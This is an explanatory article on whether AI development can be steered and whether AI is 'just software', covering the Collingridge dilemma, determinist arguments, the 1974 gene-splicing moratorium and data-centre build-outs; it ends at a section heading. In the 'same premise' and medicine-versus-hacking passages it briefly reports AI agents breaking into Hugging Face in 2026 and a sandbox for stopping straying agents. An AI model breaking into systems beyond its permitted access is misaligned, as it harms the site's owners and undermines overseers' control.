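# Can the development of advanced AI be controlled, and is AI just software?

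## What controlling AI development would mean, and what "just software" claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as translating, writing programs or proving theorems. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and several firms in China, build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. People disagree publicly about whether companies and governments can set the course of AI development or can only react to it. They also disagree about whether AI is ordinary software or something that behaves differently and depends on scarce chips, electricity and buildings. People use their answer to the second question as a premise in arguing about the first.

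### Four questions about control

Controlling AI development means being able to decide how fast AI advances, in which direction, and whether a step can be undone. This differs from making one system obey, because a company could own a perfectly obedient chatbot and still have no influence over what its competitors release next year.

"Can AI be controlled?" is really four questions:

1. **Pace.** Can someone make AI capabilities grow faster or slower?
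2. **Direction.** Can someone choose which systems companies build, in what order and for what uses?
3. **Reversal.** Can someone take a step back once its effects are visible?
4. **Prediction.** Can someone tell in advance what a finished system will do?

Prediction belongs on the list because the other three depend on it. Someone who cannot predict what a system will do has little basis for choosing a pace or a direction, and may not notice that a step needs reversing.

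A person can believe that the direction of AI development is controllable but its pace is not. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expressed this view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called the technology's progress inexorable, but the order in which people build things and the uses they choose "eminently possible to change". Yet the same essay also proposed a way to affect the pace. Amodei argued that if limits on chip sales to China gave democracies a lead of a year or two, they could use part of that lead for safety research before building the most powerful systems. Without the lead, he expected any slowdown to be essentially impossible. His answer on pace was therefore conditional even in 2025, and he has since moved further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, discusses a new Amodei essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier: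 Part 2*. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

Each of the four questions also depends on who the "someone" is. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, thought one of the most pressing problems of his time was whether "we" can control "our" technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, print a "sic" after "our", and they have a point. A company can set the pace of its own research, and a government can bind the companies within its reach, but neither is the "we" in Collingridge's question.

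This is why it matters how much control a person has in mind. Full control means that no one can defect and nothing unexpected happens, while partial control means only that people's choices shift the odds or the dates. Suppose that a dangerous capability would arrive in 2030 if nobody did anything, and that a rule binding most companies moves the date to 2032. If a company outside the rule develops it then, full control has failed, but the rule has still delayed the capability by two years. "Someone will always cheat" is therefore a good argument against full control but an incomplete one against partial control. To complete it, one would have to show that the cheating cancels the whole delay, for instance because the cheater would have got there first anyway. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read too much into a small success. A company that holds back one model for a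 month has shown some control over its own pace, but this isn't evidence that anyone else's pace can be controlled.

Public debate about AI often neglects moderate positions. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a text from each of three camps: people who fear that AI will end humanity, people who want to accelerate it, and critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance and bias. They conclude that each camp presents AI's trajectory as already fixed, which is close to technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course human choices hardly alter. Their own summaries cast doubt on that conclusion. In the first text, the writers call for an international halt or strict regulation, and people who call for a halt must think someone could carry it out. The critics, in their text, treat AI as something people can reshape or refuse. Oldenburg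 and Papyshev's claim about the effect on policy is better supported. One camp pushes for centralised control, another rejects regulation, and some of the critics regard reform as futile, so few people in these camps defend modest delays or revisable rules.

### One model, from training to download

A made-up model can carry the vocabulary. Call it Ledger, and let its job be to summarise companies' financial reports.

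Ledger's makers choose a mathematical structure and collect a great deal of text. They then train the model, which means automatically adjusting its numbers until its outputs score well. A program feeds in a stretch of text, Ledger predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the numbers so that the right token would have scored slightly higher. It does this across trillions of tokens. Later rounds reward good summaries. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line or types a rule such as "mention the debts".

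Training produces numbers called weights. If Ledger has 100 billion weights at two bytes each, they make a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and the necessary computers can run the model. Running it is called inference. The computer combines a report with the weights and produces a summary one token at a time.

Both activities use compute, the calculation available or used, which engineers count in chips or in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total measures the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb puts training at about 6 FLOP per weight for every token, and inference at about 2. With 10 trillion tokens of training text, and 10,000 tokens read and written for each summary:

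- training: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP
- one summary: 2 × 10^11 × 10^4 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP

Training Ledger takes as much calculation as producing three billion summaries, so a company that can train a model can also run it on a very large scale. If the training took 100 days, the same chips, working just as efficiently, could then run about 170,000 copies of Ledger at once, each handling 20 tokens a second. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes of millions of copies running on the computer clusters he projects for about 2027.

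Ledger's owner can keep the file and let customers send their reports to its computers, which makes Ledger a hosted model. The owner can then refuse a customer, replace the weights overnight or shut the model down. Alternatively, the owner can publish the file for anyone to download, which makes Ledger an open-weight model. The owner can still publish a better version later, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

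### Three claims inside "just software"

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI, including "software", and warns against adopting any of them without reflection. Calling AI "software" implies that people wrote its behaviour, that anyone can copy or change it at almost no cost, and that it needs few chips, little power and few buildings. All three claims are more or less true of an ordinary phone app, so nobody has to distinguish between them, but only some are true of Ledger.

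Of the claims in "just software", the claim that people wrote the system's behaviour holds up worst. Amodei observes that a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a human programmed that in, whereas nobody knows at a precise level why a model summarising a financial document picks certain words over others. His colleague Chris Olah likes to call such systems "grown" more than built. *AI is not software*, a 2024 essay for a general audience, explains that programmers write tests in advance from a specification and correct the source code when a program fails one. A trained model has no such specification, the essay adds, and its weights are numbers that no human chose or even looked at. Suppose Ledger keeps leaving lawsuits out of its summaries. Its makers have no faulty line of code to correct, but they can train it further on better examples or reword its instructions, and then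 check whether that helped.

*AI is not software* drew sharp objections from programmers. One commented that inference literally executes code, and that the weights are data, which most software also contains. That is correct, and it means AI is software by definition. But it doesn't follow that somebody can look up why an AI did something and fix it. Another commenter put it better by saying that AI is software roughly as a human being is chemistry, a description that is true but rarely helps anyone understand why a person did something.

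A more practical objection was that engineers can wrap a model in ordinary code that monitors how reliable its output is likely to be and, when the risk is high, brakes or hands over to a simpler, safer routine, roughly as self-driving cars do. The essay's author answered that this constrains the model but doesn't make the model itself controlled. Both points are partly right. A wrapper could reject any summary that omits a lawsuit named in the report if someone anticipated that omission, but it does much less to catch omissions nobody anticipated.

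The claim about copying is partly true. Duplicating Ledger's file costs almost nothing, but only someone who has the file can do it, and customers of a hosted model never receive it. Changing the weights costs far less than producing them, but it requires retraining, which has none of the precision of editing a line of code.

The claim that AI needs no physical plant is true of the model file and little else. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, describes the industry as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Nvidia has a commercial reason to stress the chip layer, but the order of the layers is hard to dispute. Ledger can't summarise anything while its weights sit on an unplugged drive.

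### The same premise, opposite conclusions

People who think that AI is software use the idea to show that AI is controllable, and also to show that it is not.

In the confident version of the "just software" view, AI is a product that its makers can improve, patch and switch off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reasons this way, though he does not use the phrase. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at "0%" and compared AI with cars, which grew safer as they advanced. Nvidia also sells a platform that confines AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to isolated environments and, the company says, can stop a straying agent within milliseconds. An Nvidia vice president said it could have prevented the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models,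 if the labs had been using it. That may be true, but the claim covers only particular systems on machines whose owner has installed the product. It does not address the pace of AI development or copies running elsewhere, and only full control could justify Huang's estimate of 0%.

The resigned view is that restricting software is hopeless because it spreads at the press of a button. Its usual image is the genie, as in the section of *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026) headed "The genie isn't going back in the bottle". That essay is by a software engineer who worries more about a few companies locking everyone else out than about rogue machines. A contributor to a 2023 mailing-list thread, whose lines appear in a message from Logan, gave two reasons: the basics take 60 lines of code, and Facebook's Llama model already runs on consumer laptops. The first reason is weaker, because those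 60 lines only describe the calculation and are useless without weights. Llama was available because someone had leaked its weights online after Meta, Facebook's parent company, had given them only to approved researchers. The leak is relevant to whether that model's release can be reversed, but it doesn't show whether anyone can train the next one.

The confident argument relies on people having written the software, with the unstated assumption that the model is hosted. The resigned argument relies on software being easy to copy, and assumes that the weights are already in circulation. Neither conclusion follows from calling AI "software", and both can be wrong about the same model. If Ledger is hosted, its owner can switch it off immediately and still be unable to predict what it will write.

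The third use of the premise is to argue that AI is beyond the proper reach of law. "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2024. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee argued that AI is pattern matching and advanced statistics, and that legislators never regulated mathematics, databases or general software (openparliament.ca). Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*, reports Amodei's answer to Andreessen, which was that the brain is "just math" too, and so is the whole universe. That answer shows that being math does not make AI harmless, but it does not address Andreessen's other complaint, that regulating math is the foundation of a new totalitarianism. A better reply to that complaint is that chips, which Andreessen includes in his own list, are physical objects that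 companies make, sell and ship, so a rule about them does not restrict anyone's math.

The word "software" can also be used simply to play down AI. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, describes a researcher who quit Anthropic over the danger to humankind as leaving "the software company" because of "software automation". But one can reject talk of AI as a creature without believing that people wrote its behaviour. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to words like "hallucination" and "rogue agency" on the grounds that they mislead lawmakers, but also describes how training adjusts mathematical weights to minimise errors. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats electricity and the internet as the fitting comparisons for AI, and electricity requires a lot of physical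 equipment.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a person with the power to steer a technology has to know when to use that power. Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early on, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later legal treatment, explains that the effects appear only once people have deployed a technology, scaled it up and built it into economic life. In Ledger's first month, its failure to mention lawsuits would be easy to correct, but nobody has noticed it. Three years later, investors have lost money and the problem is well known, but banks have rebuilt their procedures around Ledger and dismissed the analysts who used to read the reports.

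The dilemma implies that control is costly and slow, but not impossible, which fits partial control well. Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite Collingridge stop at the dilemma, but he also gave advice for dealing with it. He advised preferring decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be mistaken, and keeping several options alive so that no single one becomes indispensable. He also distinguished corrigibility, the ease of correcting a specific error, from controllability, which is how well, how cheaply and how soon the wider society can redirect the whole trajectory. A hosted Ledger is fairly corrigible, though the trajectory that produced it may not be very controllable.

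Collingridge named several things that make a technology harder to redirect. Competition leads rivals to race along a single path and stop looking for others. Experts can also be dogmatic when their organisations have a stake in the answer. This complicates the idea that early decision-makers merely lack facts, since some of the people who supply the facts have their own interests. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. She chose them because, following the political theorist Langdon Winner, she holds that choice is widest when a technology is new. A large majority of the 21 people who testified represented the technology industry.

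Some critics find the split between early and late too simple, because people can also shape a technology midway. AI partly supports their view because it arrives as a series of models. People know little about each new model at first, while the chips, buildings and habits carry over from the last one.

The remaining obstacle is scale, which also bears on the claim that AI is just software in the sense of needing little physical plant. From cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, Collingridge identified four marks of a technology that is hard to withdraw: long lead times, large units, heavy capital and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has all four, whereas a technology that needed little plant would have none. Its data centres are large enough for a government to find, count and license, but their owners have already spent the money and so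 have a strong reason to keep the machines running.

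## The argument that AI's course cannot be changed, and the gene-splicing moratorium of 1974

Collingridge thought that people lose control of a technology gradually, as money and habits build up around it, but the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate every job in the economy, think people never had much control. Their essay, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the valley floor despite any barriers in its way. It is an unusually full statement of technological determinism about AI. The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, so the founders have a commercial interest in being believed, though that doesn't make their premises false.

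### The case for inevitability

The argument starts from physical constraints. People could not build telescopes before they could grind lenses, or install electric lights before they could generate electricity. Barnett and colleagues call the web of such dependencies the "tech tree" and hold that people discover it rather than design it. They think it determines which technologies humanity will have and roughly in what order.

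Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes a list of six men who each claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and suggests that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

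Barnett and colleagues apply the pattern to AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They add that societies with no contact also develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army, much as Spain did. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

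Their remaining premise, which matters most for AI, concerns incentives. They accept that a government can restrain a technology when something else does the job about as well, which is how they explain the decline of nuclear power in the United States. They argue that the real test is a technology without a substitute, and they list cases where governments failed to restrain one. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers, but its efforts collapsed within five years. They admit one apparent exception, human cloning, but discount it because cloning would take decades at least to give anyone an advantage, and only about a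 generation has passed since it became feasible.

Proponents of this argument conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They say AI offers such advantages because a machine can in principle perform any task, so a country that abstained would soon fall far behind. For a similar reason, they expect AI that replaces workers to beat AI that assists workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

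### What the evidence supports

Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But it is much weaker evidence about whether governments can delay a technology, because Hall and Héroult both worked under patent laws that rewarded inventors, and nobody was trying to stop them. The GPT-4 example even supports the case for control. If a model follows soon after the chips it needs, whoever controls the chips has some influence over when the model arrives.

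In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago accuses the Mechanize founders of turning technology into a kind of predestination that excuses whoever speeds it up. Drago has a commercial interest of his own, as the co-founder of a company that builds AI to assist individual people. He challenges the Aztec example. People in ancient Mexico knew about the wheel and put it on toys but never built carts, which historians often attribute to a lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He also cites a Greek geared device for tracking the heavens, which had no equal for well over a thousand years, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years.

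These examples refute the claim that every society at a given stage acquires every efficient technology. They are weaker evidence against the claim about incentives, because the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts. A rival with ships, steel and horses arrived in 1519, and the empire fell two years later, though smallpox and the Spaniards' local allies contributed far more to its fall than the lack of wheels did.

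The list of failed bans is also selective. China kept the secret of making silk from spreading west for several centuries, although anyone who stole it could get very rich. The failures on the list also differ in how relevant they are to AI. The American encryption rules collapsed because encryption software is a small file that anyone can copy over the internet. They are a good precedent for trying to recall published model weights, but a poor one for restricting the training of the next model.

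Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, because any technology that people decline to build is then, by definition, one that offered no decisive advantage. The complaint would be fair if the founders judged advantages only in hindsight, but they name features that can be checked beforehand, such as whether a substitute exists and how soon the benefits come. A technology with large, quick benefits that capable countries declined to develop for a generation would be evidence against their position, and nuclear weapons come close to being such a case.

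### How competition narrows choice

Allan Dafoe gives a more careful version of determinism. He began studying the subject at Cornell University, where scholars of technology regarded determinism as a straw man. They had studied how particular inventions came about and found that people with interests and rival ideas made the decisions, so that the bicycle, for example, did not have to look the way it does. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks they were right about individual inventions but wrong to dismiss large-scale patterns, such as the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which was steady enough to predict years ahead. He published his account in 2015 and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation.

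An old objection to determinism is that technology gives people new options but doesn't force anyone to take them. Dafoe replies that "military economic competition" forces them to. Many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to copy that group or lose resources to it. Eventually, most of the surviving groups use the technology, whether or not they like the result. Dafoe cites the spread of farming as a trend that probably left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

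In this account, anyone can still refuse a technology, but they can't refuse it and stay as powerful as their rivals. Dafoe has used the example of Tokugawa Japan, whose rulers closed the country to most foreigners in the 1630s. For more than two centuries they did not keep up with Europe's military technology, and this did no obvious harm while no rival was pressing them. But in 1853 American steam warships sailed into the bay at Edo, now Tokyo, and within a generation Japan was importing Western technology as fast as it could.

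The pressure to adopt a technology builds faster when the advantage it gives is larger. Suppose two countries start with identical economies, and the one that refuses the technology grows by 2% a year. If the technology lifts the other's growth to 3%, then after ten years the refuser's economy is (1.02/1.03)^10, or about 91%, of its rival's. Many countries would accept that gap for something they cared about. If the technology lifts growth to 10%, the refuser's economy is only (1.02/1.10)^10, or about 47%, of its rival's, and few governments would accept that. The Mechanize founders assume AI's advantage would be closer to the second case.

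Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to doubt that the larger number would arrive quickly. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving fast. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine the speed of AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They don't think this delay is good, and want to know how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. If they are right, a country that held back for a few years would lose less than the Mechanize founders suppose, because its rivals would still be reorganising their hospitals and offices.

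This argument applies better to medicine than to hacking. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did not have to wait for any institution to reform. Military advantages may also come sooner than economic ones, since armed forces can buy a system without persuading a whole profession to adopt it.

Kapoor and colleagues use "technological determinism" in their own sense, to mean the belief that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will overcome every social obstacle. They attribute this belief to many AI chief executives and also to some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities. These critics may well hold this belief about AI's effects while still thinking that its course can be changed.

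Dafoe's account is more useful than the image of the stream because it is conditional. Competition forces adoption when the advantage is large and quick, when rivals can reach one another, and when they have no trusted agreement to hold back. People can work on the last condition. Governments have become better at coordinating in some areas. They eradicated smallpox and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But coordination can be slow. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb, and AI capabilities now change a great deal in one year.

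### "Eventually" is not "now"

The Mechanize founders begin by claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They later concede that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use, so their position is compatible with partial control over both pace and direction. But they deny that humanity can permanently forgo a transformative technology.

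People who argue that AI's course cannot be changed treat delay as nearly worthless, because they think the technology will arrive anyway. But delaying something inevitable can be worthwhile, as medicine is even though everyone eventually dies. Even if someone will eventually build advanced AI, it remains open when they will build it, who will build it, what form it will take and what safeguards will exist by then. The claim that it must be built now, in this form, needs a separate argument on each of those points, and the evidence from aluminium and jet engines doesn't provide one.

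Timing matters even on the founders' own estimates. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Matthew Barnett estimated about a one-in-three chance that human wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years. Barnett expects people to live on other income by then, such as investments and government support. If so, it matters whether a country has 10 years or 30 to set up that support.

The founders also urge their readers to hasten full automation because it would bring medical cures sooner. This only makes sense if effort changes the date, and if engineers can bring the date forward by joining Mechanize, then automation will come later if they stay away. Recruiting is therefore hard to reconcile with a fixed date, but it is consistent with an inevitable outcome, because a person can be sure that a gold field will be dug up and still want to be the one who digs it. Drago goes too far in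 saying that people who truly believed in an inevitable outcome would have no need to recruit for it, just as Marx had no need to write a pamphlet urging on a revolution that history guaranteed.

Drago hopes to change the form that AI takes. This approach is usually called differential technological development, and it means speeding up safer or more useful technologies relative to dangerous ones. Defensive computer security, for instance, doesn't have to come after the tools for attack. His best example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years while it could not compete with coal, until larger production made it cheap. He overstates its success a little, saying that renewables supply close to half of the world's electricity when they supply about a third. The example still counts against the claim that the order of technologies is fixed. However, the subsidies produced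 a substitute for coal, and the Mechanize founders agree that people can restrain technologies that have substitutes. Drago admits that it is unknown whether AI that assists workers can become an equally good substitute for AI that replaces them.

### Inevitability in the Senate

The belief that nobody can slow AI affects which options politicians consider. Leach grouped statements from 15 hours of testimony at the six Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 into themes, and found that inevitability was among the most common. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, presented only two options, both of which involved building AI: releasing it step by step so that institutions had time to adjust, or building something very powerful in secret and releasing it all at once.

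Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the situation to a gold rush. Two of the witnesses that day, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Leach concludes that neither Blumenthal nor Altman was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power.

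That conclusion goes too far. At the first hearing, Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, and Blumenthal published a plan with Senator Josh Hawley in September 2023 that also included licensing. A regulator that can refuse a licence can delay or stop a model. The talk of inevitability sidelined only rules whose stated purpose is to slow the whole field. Blumenthal's remark was also more a forecast about politics than about technology, and when the chairman of the responsible subcommittee says a measure won't happen, he makes it less likely.

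The evidence that senators got the idea from the industry is weaker. Leach classes eight of the 21 witnesses as technology industry and another five as partly or formerly so, which is fewer than her word "overwhelmingly" suggests. She picks representative quotations and does not count how often each theme came up. And Senator Cory Booker used the genie image at the first hearing, months before Dally did. Leach makes a stronger point when she notes that witnesses called AI unstoppable and also warned that heavy regulation would stifle it. Both claims can be true if strict American rules would only move the work to other countries. But that is an argument against one country acting alone, and senators could have asked what several countries might do together.

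### The pause in gene splicing

Scientists have tried a pause of this kind before. Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, means joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium can copy the result. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a method simple enough for many laboratories to use. Worried scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy asked Berg to do so.

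In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was splicing in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA. The letter had no legal force and did not cover most of molecular biology.

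About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should come next. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but by then wanted the moratorium simply to end. The meeting chose to let most experiments resume under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk, such as better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The participants agreed not to do a few experiments for the time being, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American biomedical research, turned the recommendations into rules for the scientists it paid. It began to loosen them within a few years, once the dangers looked smaller than people had feared.

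The moratorium lasted about seven months, and no civilian laboratory is known to have broken it. Several things made this possible. The scientists who asked for restraint were leaders in the field and gave up experiments of their own. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public money and on publishing their results, so a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble getting credit for the work. The delay was short and did little economic harm, because there was no gene-splicing industry yet. Scientists also knew that a meeting would soon review the question, and weakened bacteria gave them a practical way to start again.

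The rules came under strain as the stakes rose. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, used DNA that its collaborators had made chemically, which the rules treated more leniently. Its bacteria produced human insulin in 1978.

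The moratorium also had a much larger gap, because restraint among scientists who published their work did not bind a government that worked in secret. At about the time of Berg's letter, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons organisation. Its scientists went on to engineer disease bacteria that resisted antibiotics, one of the things the letter had asked people to put off. The Asilomar organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda.

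The people who called the moratorium wanted safeguards in place before the most worrying gene-splicing experiments, and in civilian laboratories they succeeded. They never meant to prevent gene splicing altogether, and it did go ahead, as the Mechanize founders would predict. The episode is evidence that people can control a technology's pace and direction for a short time and within one community. It is weaker evidence that delay prevents disasters, since the experiments may have been fairly safe all along.

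Frontier AI resembles gene splicing in 1974 in some ways. Its leading researchers worry publicly about their own work, and only a few organisations can afford to do it. Drago stresses how few people can push the field forward, and he reports that one researcher turned down a billion dollars from Meta. If these people jointly refused to continue, the field would probably slow. But the companies that employ them have invested enormous sums and keep much of their work secret, and no single funder can set conditions for all of the companies. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the 2023 pause letter, and the delay that Anthropic announced in 2026 covered only its own models. There is also no agreed equivalent of the weakened bacterium, a safeguard that everyone could use to judge when it was reasonable to resume.

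### Nuclear weapons and edited embryos

Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize think nuclear weapons are the true test, because nothing else does what they do. They observe that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts. Nine countries have them today, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all gave up their weapons programmes, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had made. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to around 12,000, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

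This record shows that control of nuclear weapons has been only partial. North Korea joined the non-proliferation treaty, left it and tested a bomb in 2006, and none of the big powers has disarmed. The countries that chose not to build the bomb often had American protection as a partial substitute, so the founders can cite some of these cases in support of their argument. Still, they would have had trouble predicting that so few countries would have a weapon with such an overwhelming advantage after 80 years.

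Control of nuclear weapons depends heavily on their materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large plant that inspectors can visit. Frontier AI's data centres are also conspicuous, which is why proposals to limit AI often borrow from arms control. But a thief can copy stolen model weights, which is impossible with a warhead. AI is also far more profitable than nuclear weapons. A government that gives up frontier AI might lose a large part of its future economy, while giving up the bomb involves no loss of a consumer industry.

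Editing the genes of human embryos so that the changes pass to later generations requires much less equipment. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By 2020 about 75 countries had banned the practice, and none expressly allowed it. Few scientists have wanted to follow his example, partly because most couples can avoid passing on a serious inherited disease by testing embryos and choosing among them.

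He Jiankui's experiment resembles what someone can do with an open-weight model. Once a method or a model is widely available, a small team can modify it against everyone else's wishes, and the authorities may hear about it only afterwards. The rewards come sooner in AI, however, because a company can sell access to a new model on the day it finishes testing, whereas an edited child takes a generation to grow up. Gene editing may soon face commercial pressure too, since at least two American start-ups announced plans in 2025 to develop embryo editing.

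## What it takes to build and run a frontier model: the data-centre build-out

Training a frontier model takes data centres on the scale of heavy industry, whereas editing an embryo takes a skilled team and an ordinary laboratory. The claim that AI needs few chips, little power and few buildings is therefore false for anyone who trains frontier models, though it is nearly true for someone who only wants to run a copy of a small one. It is harder to say how much control these data centres give anyone over AI development.

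### Twenty-nine months in Abilene

One of the best-documented data centres is in Abilene, in dry West Texas. Crusoe, a company that used to mine cryptocurrency, built it. Oracle owns the chips inside, and OpenAI uses them. AP reporters who toured the site in September 2025 wrote that the original plan was to build a cryptocurrency mine, but that changed after ChatGPT set off the AI boom. A neighbour told them the builders "took 1,200 acres and just scraped it to bare dirt".

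*OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, works out the data centre's construction schedule from satellite images, permits and company statements. Workers began clearing land at the end of May 2024. The first of the eight buildings was running 16 months later, and the last two were probably running after 29 months.

| Date | Buildings running | Power for computing | Cost so far |
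|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

These power figures leave out cooling and lighting. For scale, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The same ranking puts Abilene third, behind an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

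Abilene gets its power from the Texas grid and from gas turbines that Crusoe installed on the site. A substation dating from 2022 could supply the first two buildings from the grid, but the others needed a new one about five times as large, which did not look complete until July 2026. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* counts 360 MW of gas turbines, built in 13 months, and suggests that they may have been the main supply for training until the larger grid connection was ready. The companies describe the gas plant as backup, but Sam Altman said on the 2025 tour, "We're burning gas to run this data center."

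Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Liquid in sealed pipes carries the heat away from the chips and is then reused. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) compares the water needed to first fill each building's cooling system to two Olympic swimming pools, and the whole site's yearly use after that to that of about four households. That is very little water, even for a town whose reservoirs were half empty. However, Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's environmental effects at the University of California, Riverside, told AP that sealed systems use more electricity, and power stations use water too.

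The chips come in racks of 72, with 50,000 to 60,000 chips in each building. They need a fast network because, during training, each chip works on only a share of the text or a slice of the model, and the chips must combine their results before any of them can take the next step. One slow link leaves thousands of expensive chips idle, which is one reason a training run reaches only part of the speed listed on the chip's data sheet.

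More than 6,000 people a day worked on construction in September 2025. Oracle expects the finished campus and a nearby expansion to employ nearly 1,700.

### What a gigawatt costs

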